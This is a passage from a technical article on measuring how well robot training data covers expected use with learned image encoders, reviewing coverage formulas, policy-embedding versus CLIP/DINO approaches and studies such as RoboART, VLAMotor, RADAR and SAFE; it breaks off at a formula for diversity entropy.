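# Measuring a robot's input coverage with learned encoders, and the problem of circularity

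## What it means to measure coverage with a learned encoder

A robot policy is the learned controller that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. In current work on robot arms and humanoids, it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language ("put the red cup on the shelf") and the current joint readings. Engineers often train it to reproduce the movements in demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly. Whether the robot then works in somebody's kitchen depends a good deal on whether the demonstrations contained anything like that kitchen. Input coverage is the extent to which the situations a robot will meet have counterparts in a given dataset.

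Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Their developers start from a vision-language model, a network that already relates pictures to text, and train it further on robot demonstrations. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos*, write such a policy as a function

$$\pi: (l, o_t, s_t) \to (a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+N})$$

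where $l$ is the instruction, $o_t$ the image at time $t$, $s_t$ the state of the robot's body and the $a$'s are the next few movements. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot's policy, lists the same inputs and calls them standard.

### Why nobody can simply count the inputs

Counting more or less works for the joint readings. *Leveraging VR Robot Games to Facilitate Data Collection for Embodied Intelligence Tasks* (2026) divides the range of each quantity measured in 17 simulated pick-and-place runs into 20 equal bins, then computes the share of bins with at least one sample, averaged over the quantities. The robot's position in space scored 88%. This count treats each axis separately, so it misses how positions on the three axes combine. Twenty positions along a diagonal line would fill every bin on all three axes and score 100%,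 while occupying only 20 of the 8,000 cells in the three-dimensional grid.

A full grid is impractical for images. The model of Li and colleagues takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image has 150,528 colour values. With only two bins per value, the grid would have $2^{150{,}528}$ cells, and no dataset fills a noticeable share of them. Free-form instructions have no natural bins.

Comparing images pixel by pixel needs no grid, but it is a poor measure of how much two images differ for the robot's task. A small sideways movement of the camera changes a large share of the pixel values even though the task is the same. If a mug is turned so its handle points away from the gripper, the robot needs a different grasp, but few pixels change.

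How noticeable a change is to a person doesn't reliably indicate how much it will affect a robot. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a grasping robot that succeeded in about 65% of trials under normal conditions. Its success rate stayed about the same when a person stood close to the table, but fell to about 10% when the table's height changed by a few centimetres.

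### Encoders, embeddings and distance

So developers compare images through an encoder, a neural network (or the early part of one) that turns an image or a sentence into a vector, typically a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The vector is the embedding. Developers then read the distance between two embeddings as the difference between the two inputs. The usual choice is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the vectors $u$ and $v$:

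$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

CLIP represents one of two common families of image encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder. For every batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false pairings. Two images therefore tend to end up close together if the same captions would suit both.

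DINO is trained on images only. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, made several altered views of each picture (crops of different sizes, shifted colours, blur). They trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on another view of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) describes a later version with more data and larger networks, still trained without manual labels.

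Neither procedure involves a robot or an action. Captions seldom mention which way a handle points, and DINO's random colour changes train the network to give a picture the same vector whatever its tint. Experiments are needed to find out whether the embeddings lose these differences.

CLIP and DINO are separate encoders, meaning that nobody trained them as part of the policy under assessment. The alternative is the policy's own encoder: run the policy on an image, stop before the action comes out, and take the activations of an internal layer as the embedding. (The line can blur, since some VLAs contain an image encoder of the CLIP type.)

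### The coverage formula

Take a dataset $D$, a set $Q$ of reference inputs that stand for the expected use, an encoder $\varphi$, a radius $r$ and a whole number $k$. A reference input counts as covered if at least $k$ examples in the dataset lie within distance $r$ of it. Embedding coverage is the covered share:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D, Q) = \frac{\bigl|\{\, q \in Q : \text{at least } k \text{ examples } x \in D \text{ have } d(\varphi(q), \varphi(x)) \le r \,\}\bigr|}{|Q|}$$

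Ideally $Q$ comes from the operating conditions, meaning the written description of the scenes, objects, lighting, tasks and instructions in which the robot may be used. In practice it often comes from whatever data is at hand. Li and colleagues drew 8,000 random images from OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs, embedded them with DINOv2, and found each one's best match among the first frames of a dataset's episodes. One of their measures is the share of photographs with a match above 0.5 in cosine similarity, which is the formula with $k = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, except for exact ties. On a related measure, the average similarity of the best match, 10,000 episodes of their human-hand videos already surpassed the robot datasets they compared. But a general collection of photographs represents any particular workplace poorly. A warehouse robot with excellent warehouse data would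 get a low score on this measure, but that would not matter for its use in a warehouse.

Suppose five reference images show a mug on a tabletop. The table below gives each image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the training data under two encoders, A and B, using invented numbers. Let $k = 1$ and $r = 0.10$.

| Reference image | Nearest distance, encoder A | Nearest distance, encoder B |
| --- | --- | --- |
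| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |

The images are the same and there are no new demonstrations, so the 40-point difference comes entirely from the choice of encoder. If image 5 is the one with the handle turned away, encoder B has hidden the gap that mattered.

No choice of $r$ would make B agree with A here, because B has also changed the order of the distances. The radius for B would have to be at least 0.08 to keep image 3 covered and below 0.07 to leave image 4 uncovered. Changing the radius would work if an encoder merely halved all distances, since we could halve $r$ to match. The radius also affects coverage when the encoder stays the same. With encoder A, coverage rises to 80% at $r = 0.15$.

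When the data are video, a large $k$ can be a weaker requirement than it sounds, because at 30 frames a second, twenty neighbours can come from less than one second of a single demonstration. Taking one frame per episode, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Three uses of the same measurement

Which dataset goes into the formula depends on what the developer wants to know, and a bare "95% coverage" leaves that open.

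When $D$ is the training data and $Q$ is the expected use, the developer can see from the result what to collect next. Li and colleagues make this kind of comparison.

When $D$ is the test set, its measured coverage helps show how far a good test score can be trusted. A policy may have learned from a thousand kitchens but passed its tests in only two. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) generates difficult test scenes for three VLAs and uses the policies' own embeddings to keep the scenes varied. The embeddings have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so the paper compresses them before dividing the space into cells. Without compression there would be too many cells, which is a milder form of the problem that ruled out a grid of pixels.

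Finally, $Q$ can be a single new input, compared with the training data. Majumdar and colleagues embed an image with the policy and compute its cosine distance to the nearest image from normal conditions, or the mean distance to the $k$ nearest. If the distance exceeds a threshold, they count the image as an anomaly. Other researchers run such detectors while the robot is working, but Majumdar and colleagues run theirs beforehand, on photographs that an image generator has altered to show changes such as blue lighting.

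Some published comparisons have no $Q$. *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) computes a "diversity entropy" over 21 robot datasets from CLIP embeddings of three frames per sample. This number grows as the samples spread out. *EgoVerse* (2026) plots DINOv3 embeddings of clothes-folding data from three sources on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and concludes from the map that the most varied source greatly expands the visual coverage. But a dataset can spread widely over scenes the robot will never meet, so spread does not measure coverage. A UMAP map is weak evidence even of spread, because the method evens out local density.

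### A tool in use: DataEval's Coverage function

That caution about UMAP comes from the documentation of DataEval (2026), an open-source Python library for examining image datasets. The library implements embedding coverage and has been at version 1.1.0 since August 2026. The contractor ARiA develops it, hosts the code under its public account, and claims the library as its own creation in an older edition of the documentation. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) of the US Defense Department funds it. CDAO's slide set *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) names ARiA as the developer of a library for dataset analysis.

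ARiA aims the tool at data scientists, developers and test engineers, including users of JATIC, which Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes as the Defense Department's effort to build software for testing AI models. The example user in DataEval's *Supported Roles* is a programme manager with a new "ATR" project, presumably automatic target recognition. So the tool is for image classifiers and object detectors, and the result below concerns image datasets with no robot involved. A robotics team could still pass in embeddings from any encoder.

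For each image, the Coverage function finds the smallest ball around the image's embedding that contains $k$ images from the dataset. DataEval sets $k$ to 20 by default and describes 20 to 50 as typical, a range that ARiA takes from Seymour Sudman's 1976 textbook *Applied Sampling*. An image counts as uncovered if its ball is too large, and there are two ways to set that threshold.

In the fixed mode, which DataEval labels "naive", the cut-off comes from a formula:

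$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \left( \frac{2k\,\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}{n} \right)^{1/d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $d$ the number of dimensions of the embedding, and $\Gamma$ the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The formula gives the radius of a $d$-dimensional ball with volume $2k/n$. If the images were spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, a ball of that volume inside the cube would hold about $2k$ of them. An image with fewer than $k$ neighbours in its ball is therefore in a region less than half as dense as it would be if the images were evenly spread.

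That reasoning becomes less plausible in many dimensions. For 2,130 images in 128 dimensions, the size of the dataset in one of the library's tutorials, $r$ is about 2.7, so the ball extends far outside the cube. Doubling the number of images would shrink the radius by only about half a percent. The formula also depends only on $k$, $n$ and $d$, not on the content of the images or how much change a policy can tolerate.

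In its default adaptive mode, DataEval sorts the images by the size of their balls and marks the top 1% as uncovered. A dataset of 10,000 images therefore yields 100 uncovered ones whether it comes from one laboratory bench or from 10,000 kitchens, and "99% covered" only reflects the 1% setting. The mode is still useful for ranking images within a dataset. DataEval's *Coverage*, an older explanatory page, gives the example of a collection with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. The same page says that the radius is arbitrary and that the function does not identify why an image is uncovered, so a person has to look.

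The function uses the dataset as its own reference set, so $Q = D$ in the coverage formula. A condition missing from the dataset's images is also missing from $Q$, and no setting will make the function flag it. If a team recorded all its demonstrations by day, the uncovered 1% will not include a picture of a dark kitchen.

ARiA makes the same point about class labels in DataEval's tutorial *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset*. The tutorial uses 2,130 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, but leaves out frogs and horses. Counting images per class doesn't reveal the two gaps, because an absent class has no row in the count. The library finds them only when the user supplies an ontology, a list of the classes the model must recognise, and the data is checked against it.

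The tutorial also contains a class of 300 ship images that are all the same photograph with slight noise added. Under the definition of coverage, these images are excellent because each has 299 close neighbours. Detecting the near-duplicates requires a separate statistic for how widely a class spreads, on which this class scores 0.16 and a typical class scores about 1.

### The circularity

Every number so far has passed through an encoder. That becomes a problem when the encoder and the policy lose the same information.

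*Can Pretrained Vision-Language Embeddings Alone Guide Robot Navigation?* (2025) shows this in an unusually clean setting. A small simulated robot on wheels has to drive to a sphere of a given colour, following instructions that also contain spatial cues. SigLIP, an encoder trained like CLIP to match images with text, turns the camera image and the instruction into one joint embedding. The policy is a small network that receives only this embedding and outputs two wheel speeds.

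Suppose, for illustration, that SigLIP gave almost the same vector for a red sphere on the left and a red sphere on the right, and that the sphere was on the left in every demonstration. If the sphere is then placed on the right, the policy receives almost the same vector as in training, where it learned to turn left, so the robot turns left. An assessor who measures coverage with SigLIP finds a distance of nearly zero between the new scene and the training data, and records the scene as covered. Both mistakes happen because SigLIP barely distinguishes the two positions, so the coverage measurement fails in a case where it is needed.

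More data would not help this robot. It is trained to minimise mean squared error, so when the same vector requires a left turn half the time and a right turn the other half, the best single output is the average, which is roughly straight ahead. A collision occurs when two inputs that need different actions get the same or nearly the same embedding. A blind spot is a kind of difference, such as left versus right, on which an encoder or a policy systematically produces collisions. The measurement is circular to the extent that the encoder and the policy share blind spots. An encoder that distinguished left from right would have exposed the gap.

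An embedding measurement can make two kinds of error. False reassurance occurs when an input is reported as covered but the policy fails on it, and a false alarm occurs when an input is reported as uncovered but the policy handles it well. In the experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, a measurement that responded mainly to conspicuous changes would have produced both, with a false alarm about the harmless bystander and false reassurance about the raised or lowered table. A false alarm leads to some needless testing or data collection for the developer. False reassurance is the error that matters for safety, because it removes the reason to test.

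A policy can fail on a well-covered input even without a collision, because it may not have learned the right thing from the nearby training data. Majumdar and colleagues' robot was trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations under normal conditions and still failed in about a third of its trials under those conditions.

Researchers use three approaches to measure coverage. The first uses the policy's own encoder, on the grounds that what matters is which inputs are unfamiliar to that policy. Majumdar and colleagues do this, as does *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026), which groups robot states with the image encoder of a VLA called π0.5. The second uses a separate encoder such as CLIP or DINO, as Xiao and colleagues do, so that the measurement doesn't depend on the policy and can be made before the policy is trained. The third lists the physical conditions first and checks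 the data against that list, as DataEval's tutorial does with its ontology of classes, and uses embeddings only to measure variety within each condition.

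## The case for using the policy's own encoder

The argument for this approach starts from how information moves through a policy. Split the policy into two stages and write it as

$$\pi(x) = h(\varphi_\pi(x))$$

where $x$ is the whole input, $\varphi_\pi$ stands for the layers up to the point of measurement, and $h$ for the remaining layers, which turn the embedding into movement. Whatever $\varphi_\pi$ discards can't affect the movement, because it never reaches $h$. Suppose the embedding barely changes when a person steps up to the table. Then the person probably makes little difference to what the robot does, and the developer doesn't need extra demonstrations with bystanders. Suppose instead that the embedding moves a long way when somebody raises the table by a few centimetres. Then $h$ receives a vector unlike those it handled in training, and nobody can be confident about its output.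 On this view, nearness in the policy's own space is the nearness that matters to its behaviour, however large or small the change looks to a person or to CLIP.

Distances measured with the policy's own encoder also differ between policies, as they should. Majumdar and colleagues trained two policies on the same demonstrations and found that blue lighting and a changed table height hurt one more than the other. A coverage figure based on CLIP distances would be identical for both, because the two policies share the same training images and the same new images.

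The argument has an obvious gap: it is circular, because a policy's embedding cannot reveal the policy's own collisions. People who use the policy's own encoder are in effect assuming that most failures come from inputs that disturb the embedding, and few from collisions. Only experiments can show whether that assumption holds.

### Predicting a success rate from edited photographs

Majumdar and colleagues' procedure, RoboART (robotics automated red teaming), predicts how often a policy will succeed under changed conditions without running the robot in them.

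They begin with photographs from the start of held-out episodes under normal conditions. For each factor they want to vary, they write a prompt for Imagen 3, a Google image generator that can edit existing pictures. One prompt is for a large black trash can at the edge of the mat that doesn't cover any of the objects. Imagen 3 produces four versions of each picture, and a vision-language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) picks the version that best matches the prompt or rejects all four. This produces 100 edited images per factor.

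They then run each edited image through the policy. Both of their policies are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a movement remains. A context vector guides this process. The network computes it from the camera images, the joint readings and a marker on the object to be grasped. They use this vector as the embedding and score each edited image by its mean cosine distance to the $k$ nearest training images.

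To turn scores into a prediction, they need a threshold $\tau$. They take $n$ normal images that the policy did not train on, compute their scores and sort them from smallest to largest. If the policy's success rate under normal conditions is $R$, then $\tau$ is the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)\,R \rceil$$

in the list. This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a known error rate. With $n = 70$ and $R = 0.65$, the position is 47, so 23 of the 70 images lie above the threshold. As long as a new normal image comes from the same source as those 70, the chance that its score exceeds $\tau$ is at most 35%.

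The prediction for a factor $f$ is then

$$\text{predicted success}_f = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edited images with a score above } \tau}{\text{number of edited images}}$$

If 80 of the 100 images with blue lighting score above $\tau$, the predicted success rate under blue lighting is 20%.

Under normal conditions this prediction is right by construction, since the threshold flags about 35% of images for a policy that fails about 35% of the time. But the procedure doesn't check whether the flagged images come from the episodes in which the robot fails. The conformal guarantee covers only normal images, so it doesn't imply that the same threshold will work under blue lighting. Majumdar and colleagues hypothesize that it will and test this on hardware.

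### What the hardware trials found

They ran each policy at least 20 times under each of twelve conditions, more than 500 trials in total. The conditions were red, green and blue lighting; red, green and blue table backgrounds; four added objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle); a person close to the table; and a different table height. One policy was a plain diffusion policy. The other was a hybrid that chooses a point near the object, uses a conventional motion planner to reach it, and switches to direct control for the grasp.

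The rank correlation below compares the predicted order of the twelve conditions, from most to least harmful, with the order in the trials. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The mean error is the average gap between the predicted and measured success rates.

| Policy and images | Rank correlation | Mean error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid, edited images | 0.8 | 0.10 |
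| Hybrid, real images | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Plain diffusion, edited images | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Plain diffusion, real images | 0.8 | 0.21 |

Using edited images, RoboART correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would cope well with added objects and bystanders, lose some performance under new colours and lighting, and do very badly at a different table height. The method needs no trials under the changed conditions. The team then used the predictions to decide which new demonstrations to collect.

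For the hybrid policy, using real photographs from the trials doubled the mean error, although they ought to work better than edited ones because they remove any error due to the editing. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had only about 20 real photographs per condition, against 100 edited ones, so the predictions were noisier, and that may be the whole explanation. For the plain policy, however, they also changed the threshold by hand. The standard calculation flagged most of the photographs taken under changed conditions, so they recalculated the threshold as if the policy's normal success rate were 80%, although they had measured 65%. They suspect that the standard calculation went wrong because they had only 70 validation images and because this policy's embedding is so large, with 515 × 513 = 264,195 numbers. An assessor without trial results could not have known that so many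 of the flags were wrong.

Twenty trials also give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a robot succeeds in 13 of 20 trials, the estimate is 65%, with a 95% interval from roughly 43% to 82%. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly in the range of this noise, but the noise seems to be smaller than that. When the true rate is 65%, an estimate from 20 trials is off by 8 or 9 percentage points on average, and by less when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. A perfect predictor would therefore have had a mean error below about 0.09. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is about as low as these trials could show, but noise alone doesn't explain the plain policy's 0.19.

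The rank correlations are uncertain too. With twelve conditions, an observed correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The twelve conditions are not really independent either, since three are coloured lights and four are added objects.

The results also depend on $k$ and on the number of training images in the reference set. Across the settings tested, the hybrid policy's rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79. The plain policy's correlation mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.75, but fell to 0.17 in one case at $k = 250$. The settings used for the headline results are close to the best for both policies, and the team needed the hardware trials to identify them.

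The prediction for table height needs a caveat. The team imitated the new height by zooming in on the table, after prompting Imagen 3 to recolour the mat. If the new colour differed from the original pink, some of the measured distance came from the colour.

### Choosing tests by their support in the training data

If distance in the policy's embedding predicts failure, it should also help find tests that the policy will fail. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tries this in simulation with three policies: RT-1-X, OpenVLA and π0.5. An existing tool, VLATest, generates random test scenes for four tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object into another, and VLAMotor selects which scenes to run.

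The embedding is the fused hidden state, the vector that combines information from the image and the instruction just before the action head (the part of the network that outputs movements). For each candidate, VLAMotor finds the nearest training examples by cosine distance. It then calculates how well the actions in those demonstrations agree with the action that the policy chooses for the candidate. For policies with continuous actions, this "training support" is

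$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j \exp\left(-\|\hat{a} - a_j\|^2/\gamma\right)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp(-d_j/T)$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the policy's action, $a_j$ the demonstrated action for neighbour $j$, and $d_j$ the distance to that neighbour. The constants $\gamma$ and $T$ control how quickly the terms shrink. Support is close to 1 when the neighbours' actions match the policy's. VLAMotor ranks the candidates by $-\log S$, keeps those with the least support, and drops candidates that lie very close to one another, since they would probably expose the same defect.

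Liao and colleagues justify the score by saying that a policy is more likely to fail far from its training data. But the score doesn't quite measure distance, because the weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so adding the same amount to every $d_j$ leaves $S$ unchanged. In the simpler version for discrete actions, suppose a candidate has three equally distant neighbours, two of which turn left and one right. If the policy turns left, its support is two thirds, whether the neighbours are at a distance of 0.02 or 0.5. A scene far from everything in the training data can therefore have full support if its neighbours all agree with the policy.

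So the score mostly measures disagreement among nearby demonstrations. This improves on plain distance in one respect, because the demonstrated actions are information from outside the policy. If two training scenes have the same embedding but different actions, the support falls, which reveals the collision. The score can't reveal a collision between a new scene and the training data this way, because the new scene has no demonstration.

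The policies failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests that VLAMotor selected, or 92.33%. OpenVLA and RT-1-X together failed 90.38% of their selected tests (723 of 800) and 83.62% of random tests (669 of 800). The difference of nearly 7 percentage points is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but most of the 92% reflects how badly the policies do on any test from this generator. π0.5 has no random baseline because VLATest doesn't support that policy.

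The same figures imply that the policies would also have failed most of the tests that VLAMotor did not select. This assumes that the candidate pool is as hard as the random tests, which is plausible because VLATest generated both. If VLAMotor selected half of the pool, the other half must have a failure rate of about 77% to bring the average to 84%. If it selected less, the failure rate of the rest is even closer to 84%. Anyone who took strong training support as a sign that a scene was safely covered would have been wrong most of the time, probably because these policies are unreliable even on familiar scenes. In a further 80 tests on a real robot arm, the original π0.5 failed every time.

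Liao and colleagues also report a "trajectory coverage" of 82.68%, compared with 63.75% for VLATest, as a measure of how varied the tests are. They calculate it with VLATest's method and don't give the formula. Trajectory coverage is not the same as embedding coverage, and the 82.68% doesn't mean that the tests represent 82.68% of expected use.

### What training on robot actions adds to an embedding

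RoboART and VLAMotor don't repeat their measurements with CLIP or DINO, so they don't show that the policy's own encoder is better than a separate one. The most direct comparison is in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026). Its system, RADAR, retrieves the examples most similar to a test task from a robot dataset, then asks a vision-language model how the test task differs from them.

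RADAR sorts test tasks into three categories. A task is in-distribution if the dataset has an example with practically the same starting image and the same required movement. It needs visual generalization if the dataset has the required movement only in scenes that look different. It needs behavioural generalization if no example has the required movement. An embedding used for this sorting, or for measuring coverage, should therefore place a test task closer to an example that looks different but needs the same movement than to one that looks similar but needs a different movement.

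Gao and colleagues built 2,328 variations of three tasks for the two-armed robot ALOHA 2. The tasks were putting an object on a plate, unzipping a lunch bag and folding a dress. Because they varied the colours, positions, shapes and backgrounds themselves, they knew which variations needed the same movement. They compared embeddings from several VLAs, including π0, π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device (GROD), with embeddings from SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the general vision-language model PaliGemma 2, which have no special training on robot actions.

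One experiment tested whether the embeddings could find a near-copy of the test scene, with slightly different brightness and a reworded instruction ("dish" instead of "plate"). With both the VLA embeddings and DINOv3, more than 95% of the near-copies were among the closest 5% of the dataset. PaliGemma 2 and SigLIP 2 did much worse, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the rewording caused this. DINOv3 received only images, so the rewording could not affect it.

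The harder experiment was to find scenes that looked different but needed the same movement. DINOv3 lost its advantage, and the VLA embeddings clearly beat all three alternatives. GROD had the highest recall (the share of relevant examples found) on two of the three tasks, and π0.5 was the only other strong competitor. Gao and colleagues summarise the policy embeddings' recall as 80–90% when retrieving 5–10% of the dataset. More robot data seemed to help, since GROD did better than a version trained on a quarter of its data, and π0.5 did better than π0.

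The distances help explain this. In the plate task, the VLA embeddings, especially GROD's, generally shifted further when the required movement changed than when only the appearance did. For PaliGemma 2, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, the distances for the two kinds of change overlapped more.

Gao and colleagues ran a small demonstration with another VLA, CogACT. Starting from a picture of a knife on a table, they replaced the knife with a fork or a spoon that had the same handle in the same place, so the robot could use the same grasp. The cosine distance from the original was 0.021 for the fork and 0.064 for the spoon. When they moved the knife instead, the distance was 0.145. A radius of 0.10 would classify all three scenes correctly, counting the fork and spoon as covered by the original scene and the moved knife as not covered.

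It didn't always work. In a similar test, they made one visual change after another while leaving the knife where it was. Once they had added a granite counter, the distance reached 0.201, whereas moving the knife in the unaltered scene gave 0.130. No radius can handle both scenes correctly, because one large enough to cover the granite counter would also cover the moved knife, which needs a different grasp.

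The retrieval results are limited evidence for the policy's own encoder. They measure whether the relevant examples come up, not whether a policy succeeds on the test task. The encoders also received different inputs. The VLAs received all the camera views, the instruction and the joint readings, while SigLIP 2 received only the overhead view and the instruction, and DINOv3 only the overhead view. PaliGemma 2 is a fairer comparison, because its inputs and the method of extracting its embeddings were much the same as for GROD. It still did worse in both experiments, so the extra inputs probably don't account for the whole difference.

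More importantly, none of the VLAs had trained on the 2,328 variations, and none was the policy under assessment, so they served as separate encoders with robot training. The experiments are good evidence that training on actions makes an embedding more useful for this purpose, but they don't show that a developer should measure each policy with its own layers. If anything, they suggest that a weak policy is better measured with a stronger policy's encoder. Somebody assessing the version of GROD trained on a quarter of the data would have found more of the relevant examples with the full version's encoder.

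Good retrieval doesn't guarantee accurate classification either. When Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the test tasks using 20 retrieved examples, it was right 92.5% of the time for the plate task, 72.8% for the lunch bag and 55.2% for the dress. It had particular trouble with subtle differences in position and shape, such as a rotated bag or a slightly larger dress. In 18 cases it made the kind of error most likely to lead to false reassurance, classifying a task as in-distribution when the dataset contained no example of the required movement.

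RADAR can still reveal gaps in coverage when the data looks similar to the task. Gao and colleagues applied it to 35 benchmark tasks and Bridge V2, a large public robot dataset. The retrieved examples generally had similar scenes and objects, but none had the exact movement the task required.

### Familiar inputs and likely failures

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) studies a VLA's internal layers for a different purpose, to detect failures while the robot is working. It plots the embeddings of a policy called π0-FAST during ten simulated tasks, using t-SNE, a method similar in purpose to UMAP. When the policy was failing, its embeddings tended to gather in one region of the plot, even across different tasks. In one run, the embedding moved into this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot.

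This supports part of the case for the policy's own encoder, since the policy's layers evidently contain information about whether it is succeeding. But it is a problem for embedding coverage, which depends only on an input's distance from the training data. Two inputs can be equally far from that data while only one is in the failure zone. Gu and colleagues also object to treating every unfamiliar input as a likely failure, because developers build VLAs to handle unfamiliar tasks.

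Their own detector is a small neural network trained on the embeddings from successful and failed runs. They compare it with simpler scores based on distance:

$$s = d(e, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e, E_{\text{fail}})$$

Here $e$ is the current embedding, and $E_{\text{succ}}$ and $E_{\text{fail}}$ are the embeddings from earlier successes and failures. The score is high when the robot's current state is closer to past failures than to past successes. The table shows results for cosine distance to the nearest neighbours and for two versions of the trained detector. The metric is ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50.

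| Detector | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine distance | 73.93 | 80.23 | 59.51 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 77.04 | 77.27 | 58.70 |
| SAFE-MLP | 78.00 | 86.76 | 64.16 |

In simulation, plain distance in the policy's own embedding scores within about 4 points of the better detector. On the real robot with new tasks, the gap is less than 5 points, and both scores have a standard deviation of almost 6 points across choices of held-out tasks. Both methods score more than 20 points lower on new tasks than on familiar ones, a much larger difference than the gap between them. Plain distance scores 59.51 on new tasks, which is not much better than guessing, and new tasks are where a coverage measurement would be most useful.

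These scores use labelled failures as well as successes, so they don't measure coverage. Gu and colleagues didn't test distance to the policy's training demonstrations. A developer who measures coverage before any trials has only the demonstrations, which is less information than the baseline in the table uses.

A single failure zone did not appear in every experiment. For OpenVLA, failures formed many small clusters because the robot tended to freeze in different positions. In the real-robot experiments, successes and failures were hard to separate in the plot, perhaps because the tasks were more diverse. The clear zone for π0-FAST may partly be a consequence of failure rather than a warning of it. In simulation, that policy typically failed by moving the arm into odd positions and out of the picture, and such images are bound to look unusual. However, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of this policy's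 failures in simulation after the first time step, so some of the information is present before anything has visibly gone wrong.

Like Majumdar and colleagues, Gu and colleagues set their alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, using successful runs of familiar tasks. On new tasks, the detector's false alarm rate exceeded the nominal rate on three of the five benchmarks. Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that the calibration data and the new data come from the same source, which is not true when conditions change.

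A policy also has no single embedding. Majumdar and colleagues use the context vector that guides the diffusion process, while Liao and colleagues use the state just before the action head. For most of their VLAs, Gao and colleagues take stored values from the second-to-last layer of the vision-language backbone, and Gu and colleagues use the last layer. An early layer may encode differences that later layers discard, which leads to false alarms. A late layer is closer to the policy's actual behaviour, but it may have lost the detail that would have exposed a mistake. Gu and colleagues chose how to combine the vectors within the layer by checking which option best predicted labelled failures, which isn't possible before the first trials.

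### Factors that the image does not show

If a robot that has learned to lift empty bottles is given an opaque bottle full of water, the starting image and its embedding are the same as for an empty one, so RoboART will predict the same success rate. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using mass as their example. They suggest simulation for such factors, but add that simulated camera images still differ a great deal from real ones, perhaps even more under unusual conditions.

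Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in RADAR, which assumes that the important differences are visible in the first image or stated in the instruction. This may not hold for tasks such as precise insertion, where a difference can appear only during the movement. They expect the problem to get worse as datasets grow, because each test scene will have more neighbours that look almost identical.

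This objection favours writing down physical conditions such as mass, because a list can include things that a camera can't record. It doesn't favour CLIP or DINO, since they would receive the same photograph as the policy's own encoder. The policy's encoder might have a slight advantage over them if it also receives joint readings, because a heavy bottle can affect those once the robot starts to lift it. Majumdar and colleagues propose extending RoboART from the first image of an episode to several later ones, but that wouldn't be enough here, because editing the photographs from an episode with an empty bottle doesn't change the joint readings. A detector like SAFE could respond to the real readings, though only after the robot had begun to lift.

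## The case for using a separate encoder such as CLIP or DINO

The main argument for a separate encoder is that it might expose the policy's collisions, which are different inputs that the policy's own encoder maps to the same embedding. If the handle of every mug in the demonstrations points the same way, the policy may learn to ignore the handle's direction. DINO wasn't trained on those demonstrations, so its embedding may still change when the handle is turned, which would show that the demonstrations don't cover other directions.

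A separate encoder also has practical advantages. When a developer retrains a policy, its internal layers change, so a coverage figure measured with them can rise even if no demonstrations were added. With a frozen copy of DINO and fixed settings, the figure changes only when the dataset or the reference inputs change. Two laboratories can compare their datasets on the same scale even if they build different policies or haven't trained any yet. An outside assessor can measure coverage without the policy's weights, which a company may refuse to share.

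An encoder that depends on the policy helps predict how that policy will fail. A fixed encoder is better suited to questions about data, such as whether this month's recordings added anything new, but it can still share the policy's blind spots. CLIP has some, since researchers have collected pairs of plainly different images that it embeds almost identically.

### Diversity entropy

Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that video frames alone carry enough information to represent a whole demonstration. They take the first, middle and last frame, run each through CLIP, and join the three vectors into one vector $x_i$. The instruction and the recorded movements don't enter the calculation. For $n$ demonstrations, diversity entropy is

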